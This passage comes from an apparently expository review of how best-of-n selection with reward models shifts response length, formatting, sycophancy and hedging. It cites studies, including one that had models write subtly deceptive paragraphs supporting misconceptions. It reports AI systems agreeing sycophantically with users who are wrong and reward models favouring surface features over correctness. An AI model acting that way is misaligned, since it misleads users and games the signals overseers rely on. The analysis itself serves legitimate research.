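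Zhao and colleagues come closer to comparing n = 8 with n = 1, because their reference answers came from the fine-tuned model without selection. With their ordinary Qwen2.5 reward model, best-of-8 answers won 73.8% of the time, or 68.3% after length control. With Gemma 2, the figures were 65.8% and 62.9%. Length control therefore left about 77% of the advantage over an even split with Qwen2.5 and about 82% with Gemma 2. If the judge and the length correction are sound, most of the advantage from selection came from something other than length.

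A controlled test can vary length while keeping correctness fixed. For each GSM8K problem, Fein and colleagues prepared a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one of similar length (184 words). They then had a language model expand the correct solution to an average of 477 words, and measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins |
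|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

At similar lengths, the DeBERTa model couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, so its accuracy on the longer solutions is a poor measure of its ability to recognise correct mathematics. All four recent reward models did well at similar lengths but worse when the correct solution was longer. Some of that drop might be justified, since the rewriting could have introduced mistakes or awkward explanations, but a reward model shouldn't score a correct answer below an incorrect one merely because the correct one is wordy.

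Researchers could run a similar test on best-of-n by comparing each selected response with an unselected response of nearly the same length from the same pool. If the selected response is still better, the reward model's scores reflect something besides length. To measure the value of the extra length, they would also need to compare long and short responses with similar content, as in the GSM8K test.

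### When selection shortens responses

The preference for short solutions in the GSM8K test suggests that some recent reward models can make selected responses shorter. Fein and colleagues attribute this preference to training on data that developers had curated to remove length bias, and such curation can overcorrect. AllenAI-Llama-8B had the largest drop in accuracy on long solutions and the only negative within-prompt correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval. That correlation is small, so with this reward model larger pools should produce only slightly shorter answers to everyday instructions, but Fein and colleagues report correlations rather than the lengths of the selected responses.

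Later corrections to a reward model can have a stronger effect. At n = 8, the responses selected with Zhao and colleagues' ordinary Gemma 2 reward model averaged 756 characters, compared with 534 after they corrected it for length. Lamparth and colleagues tested a different correction, published by other researchers, on the same five reward models as Fein and colleagues. It reduced the average absolute pooled correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037, but within prompts all four recent models ended up with negative correlations. The strongest was −0.228, for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, which would make selected responses in the 200-word example about 32 words shorter at n = 64.

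The direction can also depend on the task. After the same correction, all five reward models had positive within-prompt correlations on GSM8K. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation was −0.099 on AlpacaEval and 0.146 on GSM8K, so larger pools should shorten the answers it selects for everyday instructions and lengthen the solutions it selects for maths problems.

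## Does selection favour lists, bold text and other formatting?

Bold text and lists become more common in selected responses as n grows, but slowly. When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, increased the pool from 1 response to 256, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. They selected responses with a reward model they had deliberately trained to favour both. Other kinds of formatting can become less common, since FsfairX, an open reward model, usually scores a response lower when it contains emojis.

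### Removing one pattern at a time

To isolate the effect of formatting, Zhang and colleagues generated answers to Chatbot Arena prompts with seven chat models. For each formatting pattern, they picked 200 responses that had it and made a copy of each with only the pattern removed. They measured how often a judge preferred the original, counting ties as half a win. A judge indifferent to the pattern should give the originals a win rate near 50%.

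| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening ("Sure, here are...") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 87.25% | 88.75% |

FsfairX, ArmoRM and OffsetBias are reward models, while GPT-4 Turbo is a general-purpose language model acting as a judge. If these preferences carry over to ordinary pools, selection by FsfairX should make bold text more common and emojis less common, while selection by GPT-4 Turbo should make both more common. GPT-4 Turbo did not prefer the copy without emojis in any of the 200 pairs.

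With 200 pairs, chance can move the result for a judge with no preference about 7 points above or below 50%, so ArmoRM's results for lists and emojis are compatible with no preference. The figure for GPT-4 Turbo on lists is also uncertain, because the paper's more detailed counts of wins, ties and losses imply 71%.

An even split is a fair standard for bold text, because removing the bold leaves every word in place. It is less clearly fair for lists and links. Numbered steps can be easier to follow than the same steps in a paragraph, and removing a link removes information, so a judge may be right to prefer the original.

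Formatting can also outweigh a difference in content. In one example, GPT-4 compared two correct answers to a question about the length of a building's shadow and ranked the more rigorous one higher. When the researchers added bold text to the weaker answer, GPT-4 reversed its ranking. They chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

### Where the preference comes from

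Selection favours formatting partly because people do. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Zhang and colleagues examined, winning responses had bold text, lists and exclamation marks more often than losing ones. GPT-4's choices favoured the same features, usually more strongly. They also favoured emojis and links, for which people showed no such preference.

Small differences in the training data may be enough to create a strong preference. FsfairX learned from about 700,000 pairs, in which 15.4% of the preferred responses and 15.9% of the rejected ones contained exclamation marks. In the paired test, it preferred the version with exclamation marks only 28.5% of the time. The half-point difference in the training data may not be the cause, but a controlled experiment shows that a small amount of biased data can bias a reward model.

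For this experiment, Zhang and colleagues started with UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by GPT-4, and deleted every sample that contained the pattern under study. They then added a few pairs of responses that differed only in whether they contained the pattern, and always labelled the one with the pattern as preferred.

| Biased pairs added | Preference for bold, after adding bold pairs | Preference for lists, after adding list pairs |
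|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

Adding 0.7% list-biased pairs, about 500 at most, raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. Most of that increase came with the first 0.14%, or roughly 100 pairs. The preference for bold text grew more gradually at first, then jumped between 0.35% and 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues treat the 57.5% for bold in the first row as a bias that survived the filtering, but it is barely outside the range that chance would produce.

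Ordinary training data can have a stronger effect than this deliberate interference. A reward model they trained on UltraFeedback pairs without the filtering preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports the same two percentages for its standard reward model, so it probably repeats this measurement rather than confirming it.

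### What happens as the pool grows

In the best-of-n experiment, Zhang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to answer 805 prompts from AlpacaEval and about 2,000 from UltraFeedback at a temperature of 1.0. They compared pools of 1, 8, 32, 64, 128 and 256 responses. They selected responses with four reward models: a clean one trained on the filtered data, and versions trained with extra bold pairs, extra list pairs or both.

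Bold text and lists both became more common with all four reward models, and the versions trained on biased pairs generally increased them more than the clean one did. The version trained on both kinds of biased pairs produced the rises to 51.9% for bold text and 64.4% for lists. Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with the biased reward models, and those policies came to use more formatting too.

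The clean reward model had no measurable preference for lists in the paired test, yet selecting with it still made lists more common. This is probably because responses with lists also tend to have other features that the reward model scores highly, such as covering more points. Selection can therefore change how often a pattern appears even when the paired test shows no preference for it.

A strong preference in the paired test doesn't guarantee a large increase either. The reward model trained on both kinds of biased pairs preferred bold text 83% of the time. If bold responses also beat plain ones 83% of the time in ordinary pools, choosing the better of two responses would raise the share with bold text from 42.8% to 59%. The observed share reached only 51.9%, even when choosing from 256 responses.

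The shortfall probably has two causes. First, the two responses in a test pair have the same content, so a tiny bonus for bold text decides the result, whereas in a real pool differences in content can outweigh that bonus. Second, the calculation assumes that the base policy uses bold text 42.8% of the time on every prompt. If it nearly always uses bold text for some prompts and almost never for others, most pools offer little choice between responses with bold text and responses without it.

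Larger pools would probably add little more. Under the normal approximation, about half of the rise in bold text would occur by n = 8, and a pool of 1,024 would raise the share to only about 53%.

### Measurements at a fixed pool size

More recent studies give less direct evidence about whether formatting increases with n. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) selected from pools of 16, 64 and 256, but tracked word count and verbosity rather than formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) measured formatting, but only in pools of five.

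Shinoda and colleagues compared the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses in each pool, using about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses from Llama 3 and Gemma 2. They counted paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown. The table shows how often the highest-scoring response had more of each, leaving out ties.

| Reward model | Characters | Paragraph breaks | Exclamation marks | Bold markers |
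|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | 54.9% | 55.9% | 67.6% | 65.3% |
| FsfairX (8 billion) | 63.2% | 57.4% | 52.0% | 67.1% |
| INF-ORM (70 billion) | 50.8% | 55.4% | 65.0% | 66.8% |

All three reward models, including the largest, favoured bold text to a similar degree. The paired test correctly predicted the direction for bold text with FsfairX, but the effect, at 67%, was much weaker than one might expect from 95.5%. The test predicted the wrong direction for exclamation marks. FsfairX usually scored a response lower for having them, yet its top responses had more of them slightly over half the time, probably because exclamation marks occur alongside other traits that FsfairX rewards.

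Under the normal approximation, 67% in this comparison corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26 between reward and the number of bold markers. At that correlation, selection would raise the average number of markers by about 0.6 standard deviations at n = 64 and 0.85 at n = 1,024. This prediction could be well off, because many responses have no bold text and the counts do not follow a bell curve.

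Shinoda and colleagues also tested the reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known preferred answers. FsfairX chose correctly 91% of the time when the preferred response had more exclamation marks, but 71% of the time when it had fewer. For paragraph breaks, the figures were 93% and 76%. Some of this gap may arise because the pairs where the preferred response had fewer of these features were harder, since INF-ORM's accuracy also fell, from 98% to 91%, when the preferred response had fewer exclamation marks. RewardBench provides little evidence about bold text. When the preferred response had less of it, every reported accuracy was either 66.67% or 100%, which suggests there were only three such pairs.

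### Formatting or length?

Longer responses have more room for lists and bold text, so a preference for length can look like a preference for formatting. In the Chatbot Arena votes, winning responses averaged 192 words and losing ones 160, but the winners also had more formatting, so we can't tell from these averages which of the two mattered.

INF-ORM provides some evidence that the preference for bold text is separate from the preference for length. Its highest-scoring response was longer than its lowest-scoring one only 51% of the time, but had more bold text 67% of the time. Shinoda and colleagues also subtracted a length penalty from GRM's scores. The highest-scoring response was then longer than the lowest-scoring one in only 26% of pools, but still had more bold text in 55%, down from 65% without the penalty. Length therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of GRM's preference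 for bold text.

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with incorrect ones and varies their presentation, to test six reward models built on Llama 3.1. On average, the models chose the correct answer 88% of the time when it was better formatted, 74% when both answers had the same formatting and 46% when the incorrect answer was better formatted. For the model with the largest gap, accuracy fell from 92% in the first case to 34% in the last.

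Part of that gap comes from length rather than formatting. When Shinoda and colleagues corrected FsfairX for length alone, its accuracy rose from 50% to 80% on pairs where the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style, and fell from 88% to 60% on pairs where the correct answer did. The correction could have such a large effect only if the more elaborate answers were also longer.

Sun and colleagues came closer to isolating formatting by comparing Markdown responses with plain-text versions containing the same words. They found ten internal features that responded to the markup. Switching those features off reduced the average difference in accuracy between favourable and unfavourable formatting from 42 points to 30. The remaining difference could reflect length, other aspects of style or formatting signals that the intervention missed.

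### Why formatting is easy to select for

Best-of-n can act only on differences between responses in the same pool, and formatting can vary where content does not. The responses all come from one model, so if it doesn't know a fact, most of them will get that fact wrong. But a single early token can determine whether an answer starts as a numbered list or a paragraph.

If 42.8% of the responses to a prompt have bold text, a pool of four has an 86% chance of containing both bold and plain responses, and a pool of 16 almost certainly contains both. But rare answers are missing from most pools of that size.

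Formatting should matter most when the answers to a prompt are about equally good, because their scores for content then differ little. Suppose half of the responses have bold text, which adds 0.2 points, and the scores for content follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation of the content scores is 0.2 points, a bold response outscores a plain one 76% of the time, and best-of-2 returns a bold response 63% of the time. If the standard deviation is 2 points, these figures are 53% and 51%. Zhang and colleagues argue that formatting is easier to manipulate than quality, but they did not measure how much each varies within a pool.

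Formatting is also easy for a reward model to detect. Sun and colleagues searched the first ten layers of their reward models and found most of the formatting features in layers 1 to 3, where language models tend to represent surface patterns. Shinoda and colleagues examined all the layers of GRM and FsfairX and found the neurons most strongly associated with style mostly in the early layers. Being easy to detect may help explain why formatting was so strongly affected by a few hundred biased pairs.

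### When formatting helps the reader

Numbered steps help someone follow a recipe, and bold headings help a reader find one part of a long answer. But in one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the task was to assign a news headline to a category, and "Arts & Culture" in bold was preferred to the same words in plain text. Bold is useless there because the answer is only three words long. If the program displaying an answer doesn't support Markdown, the reader sees stray asterisks instead of bold text.

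The instructions given to judges may affect how much they reward formatting. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following separately, and formatting preferences were weaker than in datasets that asked for an overall choice. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rating specific qualities draws attention away from appearance. The datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so this comparison alone can't establish the cause.

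People sometimes prefer the plainer answer, and reward models often miss these cases. Liu, Miao and colleagues collected Chatbot Arena comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter answer, which had no more formatting than the other. On average, five reward models agreed with the human choice only 33% of the time, with individual results from 20% to 51%. The researchers deliberately chose cases where style and human preference conflicted, so the results don't show that people usually prefer plain answers.

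## Does selection favour agreement with the user?

Best-of-n selection makes agreement with the user more common on some prompts and less common on others. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found both effects with the same reward model in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. As they raised n from 1 to 32, the selected responses were more flattering about arguments the users liked, but repeated fewer of the users' factual mistakes.

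Sycophancy means endorsing or flattering a user's stated view when accuracy or sound judgment calls for something else. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, so experiments use prompts in which the user is wrong or the user's opinion should not affect the answer.

### Three measures of sycophancy

For each prompt, Sharma and colleagues drew 32 responses from a version of Anthropic's Claude 1.3 trained to be helpful but not to avoid harmful answers. They selected among these responses with the reward model used to train Claude 2, and measured three kinds of sycophancy.

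Feedback sycophancy is the effect of a user's opinion of a piece of writing on the assistant's comments about it. The user asked for comments on a short argument, sometimes adding whether they liked it or whether they had written it. GPT-4 then judged whether the comments were more positive than comments on the same argument without any such remark. The measure is how much more often the comments were more positive when the user said they liked or had written the argument than when the user said they disliked or had not written it.

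Answer sycophancy is the change in accuracy on factual questions when the user suggests an answer, for example by writing "I think the answer is [wrong answer] but I'm really not sure". A response shows mimicry sycophancy if the user attributes a famous poem to the wrong poet and the response repeats the wrong name without mentioning the right one.

Feedback sycophancy rose with n, while answer and mimicry sycophancy fell. One plausible reason is that factual questions and questions about who wrote a poem have right answers, and the reward model partly rewards correctness. Feedback on an argument has no single correct version, so correctness does less to offset a preference for pleasing the user. Sharma and colleagues did not test this explanation.

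A general preference for warm comments would not by itself raise feedback sycophancy. Suppose comments are more positive than the neutral version 60% of the time when the user likes the argument and 40% of the time when the user dislikes it, a difference of 20 points. If selection raises both rates by 10 points, the difference is still 20. The measure rises only if selection widens this difference, so the selected comments must have depended more on the user's opinion than unselected ones did.

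The researchers also rescored the same responses with the same reward model, after adding a short exchange before each conversation. In it, the user asked for an accurate answer regardless of their own opinions, and the assistant agreed. Selecting by these new scores consistently gave less sycophantic responses than selecting by the ordinary ones. So even where ordinary selection reduced sycophancy, the pools contained responses that were less sycophantic still, which the ordinary scores had ranked too low.

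### Selecting from 4,096 misleading answers

A second experiment used much larger pools and a base policy instructed to mislead. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by how likely Claude 2 rated each one to be true. The easiest level includes the claim that climate change is a hoax, and the hardest includes the claim that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. For each misconception, they drew 4,096 responses from the helpful-only model, with instructions to write a subtly deceptive paragraph in its favour. They then used Claude 2 to check whether each response clearly refuted the misconception, which some did despite the instructions.

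Selection by the Claude 2 reward model made refutations more common, but on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the responses it selected from the full pools were still sycophantic. The figure was about 25% for an oracle, an idealised scorer that always picks a truthful response if the pool contains one.

For about a quarter of the hardest misconceptions, none of the 4,096 responses refuted the claim. For the rest, at least one did, but the reward model ranked a refutation first only about a third of the time.

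That could happen even if the reward model usually scores truthful responses higher. Suppose that 1% of responses are truthful and the rest are sycophantic, that scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, and that the truthful group's average is one standard deviation higher. In a direct comparison, a truthful response then outscores a sycophantic one 76% of the time. In a large pool, though, it has to outscore the best of thousands of sycophantic responses. The share of selected responses that are truthful rises from 1% to about 5% at n = 32 and about 20% at n = 4,096, which still leaves about 80% sycophantic.

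The 75% figure doesn't measure how often best-of-n misleads ordinary users, who don't ask for deception. It is also based on only 33 misconceptions, so each one changes the rate by 3 points. Some are debatable, such as the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a few may be true.

Direct comparisons gave similar results. The reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic paragraph above a brief correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time, though much of that preference may be for a full paragraph over a single sentence. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic paragraph, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic paragraph still scored higher 45% of the time. The sycophantic paragraphs had an advantage, because the researchers had chosen each one from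 4,096 candidates using an earlier reward model and describe no such selection for the corrections.

### On which prompts does agreement score higher?

Shapira and colleagues measured how the reward model scores agreement with the user, separately for each prompt. They used questions from a test set released by Sharma and colleagues, in which the user either suggests an answer or challenges the assistant's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

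For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user's position and 64 with an instruction to put factual accuracy first. They scored all 128 with three public reward models trained on human comparisons: a DeBERTa model (about 0.4 billion parameters), an OpenLLaMA model (3 billion) and Beaver (7 billion). On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score, so these prompts had a reward tilt towards agreement, as defined earlier. The percentage was similar for all three models, so the larger ones were no better in this respect. It was slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer.

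They then applied best-of-n to ordinary responses from a different base policy, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on example conversations (LLaMA3-SFT-v2). As n grew, the share of sycophantic selections rose on the prompts with a tilt towards agreement and fell on those with a tilt towards correction.

With such a split, average answer sycophancy could fall in the 2023 experiment even if selection raised it on some prompts. For example, if selection raised sycophancy by 10 points on 35% of prompts and lowered it by 10 points on the rest, the overall rate would fall by 3 points. The two experiments used different reward models, so the proportions may have been different in the earlier one.

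### What instructed responses can and can't show

A base policy may agree with a particular mistake only once in a hundred responses, which is too rarely to estimate an average score for agreeing responses. Instructing the model to agree with the user or correct them solves this problem, but it can also change the style of the responses. For example, an instruction to support the user may also make answers warmer, more confident or longer. Shapira and colleagues note that their reward models may have responded partly to these differences, and they did not control for length or strength of sentiment.

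The best-of-n test reduces this concern because its responses came from a separate model without either instruction. A tilt that came only from quirks of the instructed responses should not have predicted what happened to ordinary ones. But the test can't show that the reward model rewards agreement itself. If ordinary agreeing responses are also warmer than ordinary corrections, a reward model that gives higher scores to warmth would produce the same result. The distinction makes little difference when predicting what best-of-n will return, but anyone trying to correct the reward model needs to know which of the two it rewards.

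The 30 to 40% figure also depends on which prompts are included. In 1,817 of the 8,339 prompts that Shapira and colleagues list, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreeing is right. In one of their examples, the question is "What is your favorite color?" and the user suggests blue. If the figure includes such prompts, the share on which the reward model favours real sycophancy could be higher or lower.

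### How labellers' choices produce a tilt

Shapira and colleagues trace the tilt back to the comparisons that train the reward model. Take one prompt on which the user is wrong, and pair each response that agrees with each response that corrects. Let P be the probability that a labeller prefers the agreeing response in a given pair. Their measure of labeller bias is

B = average of log(P / (1 − P)) over all such pairs.

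If labellers choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in every pair, B is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If they choose it 40% of the time, B is −0.41. According to the theorem, the reward model has a tilt towards agreement exactly when B is positive. This follows because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two scores equals log(P / (1 − P)), so averaging this quantity over the pairs gives the difference between the two groups' average scores. The result assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to fit the data, and labellers whose choices follow the formula.

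B can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose that labellers choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine tenths of the pairs, but only 1% of the time in the other tenth, where the agreeing response is absurd. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But log(0.01/0.99) is −4.6, so the absurd pairs lower B to about −0.09, and the average reward favours correction.

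Best-of-n would nevertheless increase sycophancy here, which is another case where the average reward predicts the wrong direction of change. If half of the base policy's responses agree with the user, 45% of all responses are agreeing ones that score above every correction. Best-of-n returns one of these whenever the pool contains any, which happens 91% of the time at n = 4, even though the preference among labellers was only 60–40.

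Real labellers don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. A second theorem allows for this by requiring B to exceed an error term, which depends on how far the reward model's predicted probabilities are from the labellers' real ones. If the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average and all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, any B above 0.22 guarantees a tilt towards agreement. A B of 0.22 corresponds to labellers choosing the agreeing response about 56% of the time in every pair.

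The theorem doesn't explain why labellers would favour agreement, but Shapira and colleagues suggest that a labeller may find an agreeing answer kinder or may share the user's mistaken belief. If shared beliefs matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. They offer this as a conjecture and did not test it.

### Do people prefer agreement?

Sharma and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose between the persuasive sycophantic paragraphs and the detailed corrections, with five people judging each of the 266 pairs. The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't allowed to look anything up, and the mistaken belief belonged to an imaginary user, so their errors are better evidence that people can't always recognise a false argument than that they enjoy being agreed with. In a separate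 analysis of existing preference data, matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people chose.

The data used to train reward models give weaker support to the idea that people like agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human comparisons: the Chatbot Arena votes, the Anthropic data from crowd workers (HH-RLHF), and Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries to capture differences in values. A language model rated how far each response agreed with the user's claim, on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. It also judged whether the claim was valid.

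The first three columns of figures show how often the preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative, equally agreeable, or less agreeable. Each gap is the first figure minus the third, in percentage points.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
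| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

When one response was more agreeable than the other, it won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Longer responses had a similar advantage, winning 58% of the test pairs that Zhao and colleagues drew from the Anthropic data. But the two responses were equally agreeable in 40% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 52% of the Chatbot Arena pairs, so agreement could have influenced fewer choices than length.

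Much of the preference for agreement was appropriate. In HH-RLHF, the gap was much larger for valid factual claims than for invalid claims about morals or relationships. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter. They also point out a subtler risk, that a reward model trained on many examples where the user is right and the preferred response says so may learn to favour agreement in general, even with users who are wrong.

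Chatbot Arena is the exception, with a larger gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims (23.4 points) than on valid factual ones. People on that site vote on answers to their own prompts, so the result fits the conjecture that bias is strongest when one person both asks and judges. This support is weak because the three datasets also differ in their questions, the models that answered and what the annotators were asked to do. The gaps do not account for length or other differences between the responses, and the researchers did not train reward models on the data to see what they would learn.

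In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that users showed no preference for additional sycophancy. The researchers gave 1,500 participants a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to another person. Participants said which way they were leaning, and in most cases then discussed the decision with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In some conversations, the chatbot had an extra instruction to help the user feel confident in that leaning. With this instruction, the share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning rose from 62% to 77%.

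Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later decision, although the evidence for this difference is weak. All three effects are small. Participants rated GPT-5.2 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o, so the choice of model affected their usefulness ratings more than the extra sycophancy did.

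The participants were judging conversations about their own decisions, where the conjecture predicts the strongest preference for agreement. But the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, so Conlon and Schwardmann caution that their result shows only that people did not want more sycophancy, not that they dislike it in general. The participants also rated each conversation after it ended, whereas labellers choose between responses side by side. Few of the decisions concerned a person's identity or relationships, where Chatbot Arena's voters seemed to reward agreement most.

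People may like some agreement but lose interest or grow suspicious as it increases. If a reward model learned that pattern, strongly agreeing answers would be common among good responses but rare among the very best. Best-of-n would then increase strong agreement in small pools and reduce it in large ones, as with the second trait in the earlier table. Nobody has yet tested this with large pools.

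### When a judge's instructions reward agreement

Many developers now score responses using a language model with written grading instructions, so a preference for agreement can enter the scores without any human labeller. To study this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the instructions rewarded it. The instructions for social harmony included favouring responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

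For each of 20 values, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B with a judge that emphasised the value and another with a judge that emphasised its opposite. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores a group of responses to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained to emphasise the opposites and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. The difference between the first two groups grew steadily from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps. By the end, the model trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately more often than its opposite for all 20 values.

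The researchers chose values because they were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that judges given well-meant instructions can reward sycophancy, but not how often they do. It also used training rather than best-of-n. Best-of-n selection with the same judges should also favour sycophancy, provided their preference for it holds among the highest-scoring responses.

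### How often the base policy agrees to begin with

The earlier limit on how far selection can raise a rare trait also applies to agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on prompts designed to elicit inappropriate agreement and found rates from 0.18% to 47.88%. Even if the reward model always ranked agreement first, best-of-n could raise the lowest rate to at most 2.8% at n = 16 and 11% at n = 64. For the highest rate, the limit is practically 100% at n = 16. The limit is lower if a model's rate varies a lot between prompts.

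These rates also depend on what the prompt includes. When the researchers added a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 points on average and by 21 points in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. An assistant that remembers its users may therefore give best-of-n more sycophantic responses to choose from, even with the same reward model.

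## Does selection favour answers that sound confident?

Best-of-n probably makes hedged answers rarer, because most reward models score a direct answer above the same answer with an expression of doubt, even when the answer is wrong. This is an inference from tests of reward models. No published experiment seems to have tracked hedging, stated confidence or calibration (how well stated confidence matches accuracy) as n grows, so the size of the effect is unknown.

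### Three ways to sound confident

A response can state a confidence level, such as "Confidence: 9" on a scale from 0 to 10. It can omit hedges such as "perhaps" or "I'm not sure". It can also have an authoritative style, with technical vocabulary and an expert's tone. These features don't always occur together, since a specialist's answer may be full of technical terms and still contain several hedges.

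Preference data rarely contain numerical confidence levels, so a reward model has to score them by generalising from other text. It may give higher scores to answers that state high confidence levels simply because high ratings usually accompany good things.

Writers tend to hedge when they know less, so a reward model can learn to give hedged answers lower scores even when they are right. Some developers also penalise hedging on purpose, because vague claims are hard to mark as wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, allows each caption a number of hedges based on its length. Each "possibly" or "seems" beyond that limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five of them reduce it to 61% of its original value. The penalty applies whether or not the doubt was justified.

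Technical vocabulary is more common in answers from people who know a subject, and a labeller who can't check the content may take it as a sign of knowledge. A language model can produce the vocabulary without the knowledge. There is little direct evidence on whether such vocabulary raises scores, because the main tests of confidence add a phrase or a number to a fixed answer without changing its style. In the misconception test described earlier, a reward model often scored persuasive wrong answers highly, but those answers differed from the corrections in much more than tone.

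### Direct and hedged answers

Fein and colleagues compared direct answers, such as "The answer is X", with hedged versions, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They argue that a reward model with some ability on a task should rank the direct correct answer first, followed by the hedged correct answer, the hedged wrong answer and the direct wrong answer. A preference for directness is therefore a fault only when the answer is wrong.

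The first four columns of figures show how often each reward model scored a hedged wrong answer above the same wrong answer without the hedge. The questions came from a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU), factual questions with believable wrong answers (PlausibleQA) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BigBench). The last column shows how much less often each reward model scored the correct answer above a wrong one when only the correct answer had a hedge.

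| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.7% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 38.9% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 10.3% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3% | 6.1% | 23.9% | 16.8% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6% | 28.3% | 62.6% | 8.5% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% | 27.1 |

Only one of the 20 percentages is above 50%, the level the ideal ranking requires. Accuracy dropped by 22.6 points on average. On the maths problems, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. DeBERTa's accuracy dropped the least, but it was close to chance even without hedges, so it had little room to fall.

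The exception is AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA. This reward model scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version 84.6% of the time when it had ranked the correct answer above the wrong one, but only 23.5% of the time when it had ranked the wrong answer higher. Hedging therefore usually raised the score of a correct answer that the model had underrated. This may do little to preserve hedges under best-of-n, because the winner usually comes from the answers the model rates highly, and among those the direct version still usually scores higher. On the maths problems, the same model scored the direct version higher over 99% of the time in both cases.

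These answers were only a sentence long, so the hedge made up much of the text. A single "perhaps" in an answer of several paragraphs would probably lower the score less.

### A penalty for doubt, not a bonus for certainty

An earlier test suggests that emphatic certainty can lower a score too. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave the same DeBERTa reward model questions about national capitals, each followed only by the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, while expressions of certainty scored 0.82 and hedges scored −1.86.

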